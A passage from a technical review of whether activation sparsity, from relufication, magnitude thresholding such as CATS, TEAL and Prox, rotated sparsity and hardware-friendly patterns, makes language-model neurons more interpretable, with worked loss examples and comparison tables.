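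Sparsifying a model may make this problem worse. If a neuron's rare role disappears from the test data, the cutoff could have removed it, or the neuron could now fire too rarely for the sample to catch it. An analyst couldn't tell these cases apart from that sample, so a comparison needs to run both models on the same varied text, with enough of it to find uncommon activations.

### From labeled neurons to explained behavior

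We might not understand what a model does even if nearly every neuron had a clear label. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For the Dallas question, they discarded more than 90% of the circuit to make a readable diagram. They had already excluded 12 neurons that were active on every dataset and at many positions. Leaving neurons out is sensible for presenting a result, but the excluded neurons may have contributed something important.

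This is harder in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) estimates that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. A specific behavior may depend on far fewer, as it did in the agreement task, but researchers still have to find those neurons and work out how they interact.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. The update mostly cites practical needs, such as investigating misbehavior, so it is not evidence that neurons are hard to interpret. But it does mean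 that more readable neurons would help with only part of what such a team now does.

### What a sparsified model has to beat

If 90% of poles already have one main function, even a perfect sparse model could raise that share by only ten percentage points, whereas it could improve many times over on a rate of 1.7%. Small gains are also harder to detect, because an analyst would have to judge about 435 poles from each model to reliably distinguish 95% from 90%. Anthropic's SoLU ratings covered 60 neurons per model, and the top-k experiment covered 100.

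The analyst should also apply the newer methods to the dense model by splitting its neurons by sign, describing them with a current explainer, and looking at what they add as well as when they fire. Splitting by sign matters especially when the dense model is compared with models like those in Turbo Sparse, whose neurons can only have positive activations. Comparing whole neurons would favor such a model simply because each of its neurons has one pole instead of two. Its layers would also have half as many poles available for separate concepts, so the analyst should check whether any concepts have been lost.

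The top-k experiment does not yet meet this standard, because its dense baselines were tiny models with plain ReLU layers. Sparsity raised detection scores a lot over those baselines, but the gain might not be as large over the strong activations of a large gated model.

Sparsity has more room to help where gated neurons still do badly, including the middle and lower parts of their activation range and very specific concepts, such as two-word phrases. An improvement in the middle and lower range would count only if the sparse model's neurons were easier to interpret than those of a dense model whose weak activations had been cut off. For two-word phrases, the number of neurons may matter more than sparsity. In a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which has many more neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the best neuron's top passage contained the phrase 20.1% of the time.

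Early layers are also a promising place to look for improvement from relufication, because Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that their neurons are more polysemantic than later ones. Voita and colleagues found ReLU neurons in early layers that detect single words and short phrases. If relufication produced similar detectors in the early layers of a gated model that had lacked them, that would be a real improvement, but a score based on all layers could easily hide it.

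## Removing weak activations from a trained gated model

Magnitude thresholding, the last of the four routes to sparsity, sets a trained model's small activations to zero without changing its weights.

### How speed methods choose what to remove

In *CATS*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) described an early version for gated models. The engineer picks a sparsity level, such as 70%, and runs the model on 500 samples of text. In each MLP layer, the cutoff t is the size that 70% of the gate outputs fall below. From then on, the layer computes

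gate output = SiLU(z) if |SiLU(z)| ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

where z is the neuron's gate reading. Mistral 7B's average accuracy on eight benchmarks went from 69.9% to 68.9% at 50% sparsity and 67.1% at 70%, then collapsed to 43.7% at 90%.

Replacing SiLU with ReLU, also without further training, reduced accuracy to 32.3%. One likely reason is that ReLU removes large negative values and keeps tiny positive ones, whereas a cutoff on absolute value ignores sign. At 70% sparsity the cutoff is about 0.15, so a neuron stays on if its gate value before SiLU is between about −2.9 and −0.37. But SiLU's output never falls below about −0.28, so any cutoff above 0.28 removes all activity from negative gate values, as ReLU does.

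CATS uses only the gate to decide which neurons to turn off, so it does not always remove the weakest activations. With a cutoff of 0.15, it turns off a neuron with a gate reading of 0.2, because the gate output is only 0.11, even if a second reading of 20 would make the activation 2.2. It keeps a neuron with a gate reading of 2 and a second reading of 0.05, though the activation is only 0.09. Yin and Li found that without training, the second reading was a much better guide than the gate to which neurons to keep at high sparsity. After the model was trained to be sparse, the gate was the better guide. This suggests that training for sparsity, unlike applying a cutoff to a finished model, gives the gates more control over which neurons matter.

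*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) introduced TEAL, which sets inputs with magnitudes below a cutoff to zero for every weight matrix, in attention layers as well as MLP layers. Llama 3 8B's perplexity rose from 5.87 to 6.21 at 40% sparsity, 6.67 at 50% and 9.06 at 65%. These percentages cover the whole model, so they are not directly comparable with those for CATS, where 50% sparsity in the MLP layers amounts to about 25% overall. TEAL generated text up to 1.53 times as fast at 40% sparsity and 1.8 times as fast at 50%.

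Newer work ranks neurons by their full activation, the product of the gate output and the second reading. To save compute, Liu and colleagues in *Prox* first estimate every activation using weights rounded to four bits and only the larger entries of the layer's input. They then compute the neurons that seem strongest with the original weights. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the estimated selection overlapped with the true one by 82% on average, and most mistakes involved neurons close to the cutoff. Prox generated text up to 1.99 times as fast at 70% sparsity.

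### What a cutoff does to one neuron

Consider a single layer where only the neurons' activations face a cutoff. Each activation either keeps its exact value or becomes zero:

new aᵢ = aᵢ if |aᵢ| ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

The neuron's strongest activations therefore occur on the same text as before, with the same values. A neuron that is strongly active on both French and computer code stays that way. If it is strongly active on French but only weakly active on code, only the French activations remain, though its weights still respond to both.

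Speed methods normally use one cutoff for a whole layer, so "weak" means weak compared with the layer's other neurons. With a cutoff of 0.5, a neuron whose activations reach 20 still fires at 3% of its maximum. Another neuron, whose activations never exceed 0.4, never fires after the cutoff is applied, even if its strongest examples had a clear meaning. An analyst who wants to keep only the top of each neuron's range needs a separate cutoff for each neuron.

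The size of an activation is also an imperfect guide to its effect. A neuron adds aᵢwᵢ to the running state, so a small activation can contribute a lot if the output vector wᵢ is long. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this in the TEAL paper but find that ranking by activation size works well in practice.

### Indirect changes when many layers are sparse

Thresholding in one layer changes the input to every later layer. Let δ be the total change that earlier cutoffs make to the state a neuron reads. A linear reading r · x then becomes

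r · (x + δ) = r · x + r · δ

Removing weak activations shifts each of a later gated neuron's two readings by r · δ, where r is the weight vector for that reading and δ is the change in the neuron's input. This shift should usually be small, because the removed contributions point in many directions and partly cancel. But they can also add up. If 100 weak activations each raised a reading by 0.05, removing them all lowers it by 5. If each had lowered it by 0.05, removing them raises it by 5, and the neuron could start firing on text where it used to be nearly inactive.

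A thresholded neuron can respond to somewhat different text even though its weights are the same. But nothing pushes these changes in response toward a more coherent concept, because thresholding lacks the feedback that training uses to correct a neuron that interferes with a prediction.

TEAL disturbs neurons more directly because it also removes small entries from their input, which can change even a neuron's strongest activation. Liu and colleagues argue in *Prox* that this causes errors to build up, since TEAL's second cutoff in each MLP layer acts on activations that the first has already altered. Prox uses its rough estimates only to choose neurons, which avoids this problem within a layer but not between layers.

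The damage also depends on where in the text a cutoff applies. TEAL's developers found that most of the harm in processing a prompt came from applying the cutoff to the first few tokens, probably because attention layers rely on them heavily, so they did not apply it to those tokens.

Perplexity can stay low even if individual neurons behave differently after weak activations are removed, because changes in different neurons can cancel out. Correlating each neuron's activations before and after the removal, as suggested for relufication, would show how much they change, but the papers on speed report only perplexity, accuracy and running time.

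### How much sparsity gated models tolerate

Different methods use different cutoffs, which makes their results hard to compare. Szatkowski and colleagues used one rule for all models. For each token, the rule keeps the smallest set of activations whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the layer's total. For example, the absolute values of the activations 6, −2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 10, so with p = 0.9 the rule keeps the first three. A token that strongly activates a few neurons therefore has fewer active neurons left than one whose activity is spread out.

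They then measured each model's critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. Across Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, critical sparsity was higher for full neuron activations than for gate outputs, second readings or the layer's inputs. It also tended to rise with model size.

The share of activations that could be removed also varied between tasks. LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by gradually filling in masked text, could lose 83% of its neuron activations on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but only 51% on WinoGrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. The average across tasks was 68%, noticeably higher than for ordinary Llama models of that size.

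Szatkowski and colleagues therefore doubt that a cutoff chosen on one collection of text will suit other tasks. The same problem affects interpretability, because an activation that seems dispensable on web text may be necessary for another task, where a description of the neuron that ignores it would fail.

Mixture-of-experts models can also be sparse inside each expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts on each token, the experts tolerated at least as much sparsity as dense models, and some tolerated far more than the average expert in their layer. This is relevant to the best-known recent result on neuron sparsity, which also comes from a mixture-of-experts model.

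### Strong activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Tigges and colleagues (November 2026) removed weak activations to learn which ones the model needs, rather than to make it faster. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose MLP layers contain many gated experts. For each token, the experts the router selects together have 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping only the 320 strongest activations in each layer, and removing the other 92.2%, raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

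The 2.9% increase in loss is modest, but it has a larger effect on perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. If the loss started at 2, perplexity would rise by about 6%. The relufied model of Lomeli and colleagues, described earlier, reached 89% sparsity with a loss only 0.7% above its control. The models are too different for a precise comparison, but further training probably allows more sparsity for the same increase in loss.

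To learn what the neurons do, Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive an activation and which later ones use it, then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron with one mode can still respond to more than one concept, because texts about unrelated subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in each.

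AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in several ways. In one test, another model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Random text is easy to reject, so this result is only weak evidence that the descriptions are specific enough.

A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activations token by token, within its high-activation range. The researchers switched the neuron off, put the simulated activations in its place, and measured

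recovery = damage undone by the simulation / damage that could be undone

The simulation recovered 73% of the most that could be restored, rather than 73% of all the damage from switching the neuron off. If switching it off raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be undone, 73% recovery would mean undoing about 0.006. This test is more demanding than detection because a simulation has to match the timing and strength of activations closely enough to preserve the neuron's effect on the model.

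The descriptions also helped the team write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what increases the neurons' activation, but it doesn't rule out other causes, especially of weak activation.

### Why stronger activations matter more and are easier to describe

Most of a neuron's influence came from about 6% of its activations: the positive ones above the 97th percentile and the negative ones below the 3rd. Tigges and colleagues write that "the stronger a firing, the more the model depends on it", and that stronger firings are also easier to describe precisely.

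A weak activation adds less to the output than a strong one from the same neuron, because the neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector. An activation of 10 therefore adds a vector 50 times as long as an activation of 0.2. The small rise in loss after removing weak activations suggests that they mostly don't matter more in total, even though there are so many of them.

The second part also has a plausible geometric explanation. A neuron is strongly active only when the input aligns closely with the directions it reads, so the inputs that activate it most strongly tend to have something in common. Many unrelated inputs can activate it weakly, because each overlaps slightly with those directions. This would explain why Shabalin and Piotrowski, using a different model, found neurons much easier to tell apart by their strongest activations than by their full range of activations.

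Tigges and colleagues say, however, that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. If such a neuron has two unrelated functions with equally strong activations, no cutoff can separate them.

### Weak activations that do useful work

A sparsified model can lose a particular ability even when its average loss rises only slightly. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the sparsified model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which the gate and the second reading are both negative. Such an activation is at most about 0.28 times the size of the second reading, so removing the smallest activations would remove many of them, even when they help the model reason.

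The "again" neuron that Gerstner and Schütze examined is one example of weak, double-negative activity with a clear meaning.

*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* offers stronger evidence that weak activity has specific functions. A pre-activation is the value that enters the activation function, and when it is negative, SiLU and GELU output only a small value. The researchers selected a small group of neurons and set only their negative pre-activations to zero. Perplexity rose substantially and performance on two grammar tests fell sharply. Doing the same to many more neurons outside this group left grammar performance largely intact, even when the researchers changed enough neurons to raise perplexity by the same amount. This control lowered performance on tests of other abilities more than the original intervention did.

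Removing weak activations can delete an ability without changing average loss much, so two models with the same perplexity can have lost different abilities. Results on reasoning models are mixed. Szatkowski and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-4B and found that the reasoning version tolerated slightly more sparsity on school math problems. It did worse on a general knowledge test because sparsity made its answers longer and many exceeded the length limit.

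### Twenty-three models and the shared expert

The 92.2% figure comes from a single model, so inneratom-ai (November 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense and six were mixtures of experts. The study allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. This agrees with the trend that Szatkowski and colleagues found. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold:

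| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of active neurons limits how easily a person can account for everything that contributes to one prediction, and this gets harder in larger models. The share of neurons that are active is more relevant to individual neurons because it equals their average firing rate in the thresholded model.

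Even in the best Gemma 3 result, the average neuron fires on more than one token in five. In the Sparse Transformer, where training with a top-k rule greatly improved detection scores, the average was about one in a thousand. A neuron that fires on a fifth of all tokens could still represent something broad, such as a grammatical role, but it is unlikely to respond only to a narrow concept. Simply raising the cutoff until neurons fired on one token in a thousand would increase the loss a lot.

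Qwen3.6-35B-A3B looks much sparser than the dense models partly because Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert in each layer untouched and did not count it. This expert processes every token, alongside the experts that the router selects. According to inneratom-ai, counting it raises the share of active neurons kept under Tigges and colleagues' rule from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, so that weak ones in the shared expert could also be removed, keeping only 12% gave the same loss. The original figure therefore overstates the model's sparsity, but the model is still much sparser than Gemma 3 when the shared expert is counted.

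### Selectivity that comes from the router

Neurons in experts often seem unusually selective, because their strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens. inneratom-ai found that this was true only on the tokens the router sent to each expert. The router groups similar tokens together, so a neuron may look selective because its inputs vary little.

To check this, the study replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard method for clustering data points by similarity. Neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked almost as selective with these groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens rather than from the neurons themselves.

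Herbst and colleagues found that expert neurons are less polysemantic than dense ones, and that the gap is larger in models that select a smaller share of their experts. The router's sorting of inputs could also explain this, because finer sorting would make neurons look more selective even if they responded to the same features as before. A dense model has no router, so thresholding can't give its neurons this kind of selectivity.

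The k-means check did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues used. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on the current token, so inneratom-ai cautions against assuming the same result. The check is also relevant to how selective neurons seem, not to whether removing their weak activations raises the loss.

### Whether thresholding makes neurons more interpretable

The evidence suggests that thresholding mainly shows which part of a neuron's range matters. If detection scores rise, as for the hypothetical travel neuron, it is because thresholding removed activations that the description didn't cover.

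Removing weak activations may also raise scores only slightly. For the Gemma 2 9B neurons that Paulo and colleagues tested, the rise was 0.02, and the median score stayed below 0.6. Tigges and colleagues report 95% accuracy against random text. The models and tests differ, but removing weak activations is unlikely to explain most of the gap between these results. The use of agents that can run experiments to write the descriptions probably explains more of it, and the newer model may too. Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main function also comes from a model that had not been sparsified.

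Thresholding leaves fewer activations to explain for someone who deploys the thresholded model, though the neurons themselves are no easier to interpret. An analyst studying the original model also has to account for the weak activations, including any that support grammar or reasoning.

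## Why sparsity tuned for speed need not give each neuron one concept

Thresholding leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't make a neuron learn a cleaner concept. Training with sparse activations could, and may have done so in the top-k experiment. But engineers tune sparsity to keep prediction loss low and running time short, and a layer can achieve both with neurons that each respond to several unrelated things.

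### Sharing a neuron can lower the loss

Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to make language models sparse partly because of how these models are trained. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common contexts, each followed by its own token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. The model can make one set of predictions when the neuron is on and another when it is off.

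The model's loss is lower when the neuron fires on both contexts A and B than when it fires only on A, even though A and B have nothing in common. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has no loss there. On every other context it has to spread its probability over 999 tokens, for a loss of ln 999, or about 6.91, so the average over A and B is about 3.45. If the neuron fires on both, the model gives each of their tokens a probability of one half, and the average falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss on the other 998 contexts also falls very slightly, because there are fewer tokens left to choose from.

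Adding more contexts to the neuron helps further. If it fires on a share p of N equally common contexts,

loss = ln N − H(p), with H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H(p) is largest at p = ½, so the best single neuron fires on 500 of the 1,000 unrelated contexts. A sparsity limit prevents this, but a neuron can still cover several contexts. Take a layer of 100 neurons in which exactly one is active on each token, which is 99% activation sparsity. If each neuron covers ten contexts, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.30. If 99 neurons cover one context each and the last covers the other 901, the loss is about 6.13. The solution with the lower loss has no monosemantic neurons, even though there is no superposition when only one neuron is active on each token. This would explain why Bricken and colleagues still found polysemantic neurons when only one could be active at a time.

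With 1,000 neurons, each context in the example could have its own, and the loss would be zero. Real text has far more contexts than any layer has neurons, but it is less arbitrary than the example. Many contexts have similar continuations, and because a neuron has only one output vector, grouping those contexts raises the loss less than grouping unrelated ones. Minimizing the loss therefore encourages some coherence, though mainly in what a neuron predicts. The "John" neuron, which fires on both a password cracker and a Gospel author, is coherent in this way.

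The argument also depends on the model being trained with cross-entropy loss. Bricken and colleagues note that squared error may favor neither solution, or may favor the monosemantic one. With four equally common contexts, for example, the squared distance between the predicted and correct probabilities averages 0.5 whether the neuron covers one context or two. If context A is twice as common as each of the others, the average is 0.40 when the neuron covers only A and 0.47 when it covers both A and B. SAEs are trained on squared error, so sparsity can be better at producing monosemantic neurons in an SAE than in the language model the SAE describes.

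### Ninety percent sparsity is dense by the standard of concepts

A neuron in a layer with 90% activation sparsity fires on 10% of tokens on average. If a concept is present on 0.1% of tokens, the neuron fires 100 times as often as the concept occurs. Even if it never misses the concept, at least 99% of its activity is on something else:

share of firings that the concept explains ≤ concept's frequency / neuron's firing rate

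For a concept on one token in a thousand, models described earlier compare as follows:

| Model | Average firing rate | Most that the concept can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Gemma 3, weak activations removed | 21.5% | 0.5% |
| Relufied 0.8B model of Lomeli and colleagues | 11% | 0.9% |
| ReLU model of Cetin and colleagues | 0.5% | 20% |
| Sparse Transformer, k = 8 | 0.1% | 100% |

Some concepts are common, so a neuron for nouns or for text inside quotation marks could fire on 10% of tokens and still be monosemantic. But a layer can't consist mostly of such neurons if it also has to represent rare concepts such as chemical names and Gospel authors.

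Firing rates also vary widely within a layer. If a small group of neurons accounts for most of the activity, the rest could be very specific even at 90% sparsity. A neuron that fires on 10% of tokens may also fire strongly on only a few of them, and its strongest activations tend to be the ones that matter. So the calculation shows that neurons in a 90% sparse layer could easily be polysemantic, but it doesn't prove that they are.

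### Zeros that are not in the neurons

Some methods save computation by zeroing values other than neuron activations. TEAL sets small values to zero in the inputs to every weight matrix. Many of the resulting zeros are in coordinates of the running state, which researchers don't generally expect to represent one concept each.

Newer methods change the coordinates first. Suppose two coordinates of the state are always equal, as in (3, 3) or (−2, −2). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns these into (4.24, 0) and (−2.83, 0). The second coordinate is now always zero, so the computer can skip half the work without any error. If Q is the rotation matrix, x the state written as a row and W a weight matrix, then

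xW = (xQ)(QᵀW)

because QQᵀ is the identity. An engineer can compute QᵀW in advance, and the model's output stays the same until the engineer starts removing entries of xQ.

*La RoSA* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) chooses Q by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's inputs vary most, and then keeps the largest entries of the rotated state. At 40% sparsity, Llama 2 7B ran 1.30 times as fast and its perplexity rose by only 0.17. *RoShift* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for how strongly the weights amplify each direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing half the entries caused an error in the affected matrices' outputs of 2.11% without rotation, 1.33% with principal components and 0.70% with *RoShift*'s rotation.

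A direction along which the state varies a lot may not mean anything to a person, and each rotated coordinate usually mixes many of the original ones. The rotation also doesn't change the neurons, since each one still computes the same value from the state, apart from the error from the removed entries.

Song and colleagues also change what counts as zero. With SiLU, the output of a neuron's gate usually clusters around some value other than zero. They find its median mᵢ and split the activation in two:

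aᵢ = (f(gᵢ · x) − mᵢ)(uᵢ · x) + mᵢ(uᵢ · x)

The second part is linear in x, so one precomputed matrix can supply it for all neurons. For the first part, the computer skips neurons whose gate outputs are close to their medians. If the median is −0.2, a neuron with a gate output of −0.2 counts as inactive, although it still affects the layer's output through the precomputed matrix. A neuron with a gate output of exactly zero may count as active. Interpreting skipped neurons as "off" would therefore be a mistake.

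This objection applies less to the MLP's hidden units. Liu and colleagues leave these in their original coordinates because the entry-by-entry multiplication in a gated layer prevents them from merging a rotation into the weights. So when a method sets hidden units to zero, they are usually the neurons themselves. But a reported sparsity of 50% may include both zeros in neurons and zeros in rotated coordinates, so we can't infer much about neurons from it without knowing where the zeros are.

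### Zeros that suit the hardware

A zero saves time only if the computer can find and skip it quickly. Activation zeros depend on the input (*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, 2025), so software has to detect them while the model runs, which ordinary processors do poorly. Engineers therefore want zeros in predictable numbers and convenient places.

Liu and colleagues use a top-k rule because fixed cutoffs gave Llama 3 8B different levels of sparsity on different texts, which made its speed uneven. A constant k makes the speed predictable, but the number of relevant neurons varies by token. In the ReLU model of Cetin and colleagues, "Vermont" activated many more neurons than "doi" did. A constant k may therefore keep irrelevant neurons for tokens like "doi" and drop relevant ones for tokens like "Vermont".

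A neuron's placement can matter even more. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) explains that existing hardware can't exploit arbitrary patterns of zeros, so engineers use regular ones. In the 2:4 pattern, at most two of every four neighboring values are non-zero. If three neurons in the same group respond to something in the text, at least one of them must be set to zero, while a group with only weak activations can keep two of them. Neurons end up in the same group by chance during training. *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible (N:M) Activation Sparsity* (2025) compared patterns that all remove half the activations. Keeping 16 of every 32 retained over three times as much accuracy as keeping two of every four, which suggests that small groups often remove activations that the model's accuracy depends on.

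Scattered reads from flash memory are slow, and *VLM in a flash* (2025) reports that choosing neurons by activation size alone performs badly when a device reads weights from flash. Its method selects chunks of neurons instead, so an irrelevant neuron may stay active because it is stored next to a useful one.

Models also often process several tokens at once, and the computer can then skip a neuron only if it is inactive on all of them. *Activation Concentration* (2026), a study of diffusion models, gives a simple approximation of how often this happens. If a neuron is inactive on each of M tokens with probability p, independently of the others, it is inactive on all of them with probability p^M. For p = 0.9, that is 43% with 8 tokens and 3% with 32. For p = 0.999, it is still 97% with 32 tokens.

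Here, neurons that fire very rarely are useful for both speed and interpretability. But engineers can also get zeros shared across tokens by making neighboring tokens use the same units. *BlockFFN* (2025) adds a training loss that does this for the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Applied to neurons, such a loss would favor a neuron that stays on throughout a passage about education over one that fires only on the word "school". The education neuron might be easy to understand, but an arbitrary set of neurons that switched on and off together would satisfy the loss just as well.

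*Polar Sparsity* (2025) found that as more unrelated texts were processed in one batch, fewer neurons stayed inactive for all of them. In relufied Llama models, the share of inactive neurons varied so much that the researchers chose to skip attention heads instead of neurons. A relufied model could therefore have neurons that are easier to interpret and still run no faster on a server that processes many texts at once.

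### Too few active neurons

Lowering k, the number of neurons active on each token, without adding neurons makes the average neuron fire less often, but it also limits what the layer can represent on one token. If fewer neurons are active than there are relevant facts, the layer has to leave some facts out or use neurons for combinations, such as "past tense and inside dialogue".

A neuron that responds to a combination of two concepts fires rarely and may be easy to describe, so it can get a high detection score. But like the ReLU experts in the chess study, it is no better at detecting either concept alone.

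Limited width instead forces some neurons to fire on any of several unrelated contexts when there are more contexts than neurons, as in the loss example. The dense layer that Korznikov and colleagues trained to imitate a wider sparse one ended up with neurons like this. Relufying an existing model imposes both limits, because the model keeps its original width while fewer of its neurons can be active.

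SAEs offer some evidence on how these limits interact. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs of two widths for Gemma 2 2B. They measured how differently each feature activates across classes of text, such as sports and business news. Their separability score is 0 if a feature's activations have the same distribution in every class, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

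| Features | Active at once | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia topics | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| 16,000 | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 65,000 | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| 65,000 | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

At each width, the sparser SAE separates the classes better on all five datasets. This is the best evidence against the worry about capacity, at least for SAEs. Width seems to help as well. But the scoring rule gives a feature the maximum score whenever all its activations fall in one class, so a feature that fires only once always gets the maximum. Rare firing may therefore account for part of the advantage.

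The sparser SAEs had no such consistent advantage when the researchers tried to remove a concept from the model using attenuation via posterior probabilities, which reduces each activation according to how likely it is to have come from the target concept. They subtracted the average drop in accuracy on other concepts from the drop on the target, and did the same for the model's confidence. By these measures, the denser SAE did better in nine of ten comparisons with 65,000 features, and each did better in five with 16,000. But the denser SAEs also harmed perplexity more in eight of ten cases. Features that are easier to tell apart evidently don't always give more precise control.

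These results apply to models only by analogy, because SAEs train on squared error and the original model's "neurons" in this study are coordinates of the running state, not hidden units of an MLP layer.

### Why training might still align neurons with concepts

There is good reason to expect neurons to be more meaningful than arbitrary directions, because an activation function acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have the values (3, −3), ReLU turns them into (3, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the values become (4.24, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −3). The layer's output therefore depends on the choice of axes, so training can make use of the particular axes it has.

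That makes single-concept neurons possible but doesn't guarantee them. SoLU was designed to encourage features to align with individual neurons, yet features still seem to have stayed hidden, spread across many neurons.

Abedsoltan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that neurons can specialize without any pressure toward sparsity. In their clustered data, each cluster has a mean that identifies it and a separate direction that determines the answer. Many neurons specialized in both the mean and the answer direction of a single cluster, although the network had no cluster labels or router. When the researchers gave the neurons random orientations as a control, almost none counted as specialized. Specialization persisted even when different clusters' directions overlapped.

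Sharing has a drawback in this problem that it lacks in the loss example. On an input from cluster A, the direction that matters for cluster B varies at random. A neuron that responded to both directions would add this variation to its output, and other neurons would have to cancel it. Specialized neurons avoid this because each responds to only one of the directions.

Specialized neurons also seem to help the network learn from fewer examples. The researchers compared the network with a Recursive Feature Machine, a method that learns one set of important directions for all inputs. The two did about equally well with one or two clusters, but the network did better with more. In a simplified setting, the researchers prove that the number of examples a network needs to learn the task grows only polynomially with the number of clusters. For methods limited to one shared low-dimensional set of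 directions, it grows faster than any polynomial. Training may therefore produce specialized neurons because they improve prediction, even when interpretability isn't a goal.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. The networks had one hidden layer and were trained on squared error, a loss that Bricken and colleagues exempt from their argument. They also had 4,096 neurons for 25 clusters, so there was little need for one neuron to represent several clusters. Specialization didn't depend on exact zeros, since it was more common with GELU than with ReLU. The result supports the idea that neurons can come to represent single concepts, but not that adding zeros for speed would make them do so.

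### More interpretable models without sparser activations

Two other designs suggest that the models with the clearest neurons need not be the sparsest, so activation sparsity may not be what makes neurons interpretable.

*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* presents CRATE, a transformer with a sparse-coding step in place of the MLP. The step computes its activations in two passes:

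a′ = ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ)

a = ReLU(a′ + ηDᵀ(x − Da′) − ηλ)

The columns of D are the neurons' vectors, η is a step size and λ sets how strongly the layer suppresses weak activations. After the first pass, Da′ is the part of the input that the active neurons account for. The second pass responds to the remainder, so a neuron's activation falls if other neurons already account for the part of the input it responds to.

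On random text, the average simulation score was 0.051 for the 12-layer CRATE model and 0.027 for a comparable GPT-2. With six layers, the scores were 0.064 and 0.031. GPT-2 did better in the one-layer comparison, and all these scores are very low. CRATE also predicts text less well than GPT-2. This is less likely to be the only reason for its higher scores, because an earlier CRATE checkpoint with a higher loss had lower scores.

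The CRATE activations that the researchers scored are denser than GPT-2's. A CRATE layer replaces the running state instead of adding to it, so its activations have to carry everything the next layer needs, whereas GPT-2's carry only an update. The two models' sparsity is therefore not directly comparable. But CRATE's neurons fire more often than GPT-2's, so less frequent firing can't explain their higher scores.

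The same study shows that a comparison of sparse and dense units can come out either way depending on the length of the excerpts used for scoring. The researchers trained SAEs on the activations of three small CRATE models. On excerpts of 64 tokens, the SAE features averaged 0.06 and CRATE's own neurons 0.08. On excerpts of eight tokens, the features averaged 0.17 and the neurons 0.11.

The other design makes the connections sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The models' activations are only mildly sparse, with one in four non-zero.

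For 20 simple coding tasks, the team looked for the smallest part of each model that could do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in a weight-sparse model than in a dense model with the same prediction loss. One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron in its first MLP layer detects opening quotes, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The second neuron has a clear meaning, but a method that looked only at whether it was active would miss the difference between double and single quotes.

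Gao and colleagues found that models with sparser weights could have more active units before those units became polysemantic. So the activation sparsity a model needs for each neuron to represent one concept may depend on how its neurons are connected. The researchers also write that feature quality seems closely related to activation sparsity. Some neurons in their models still take part in several concepts, especially in the more complex tasks.

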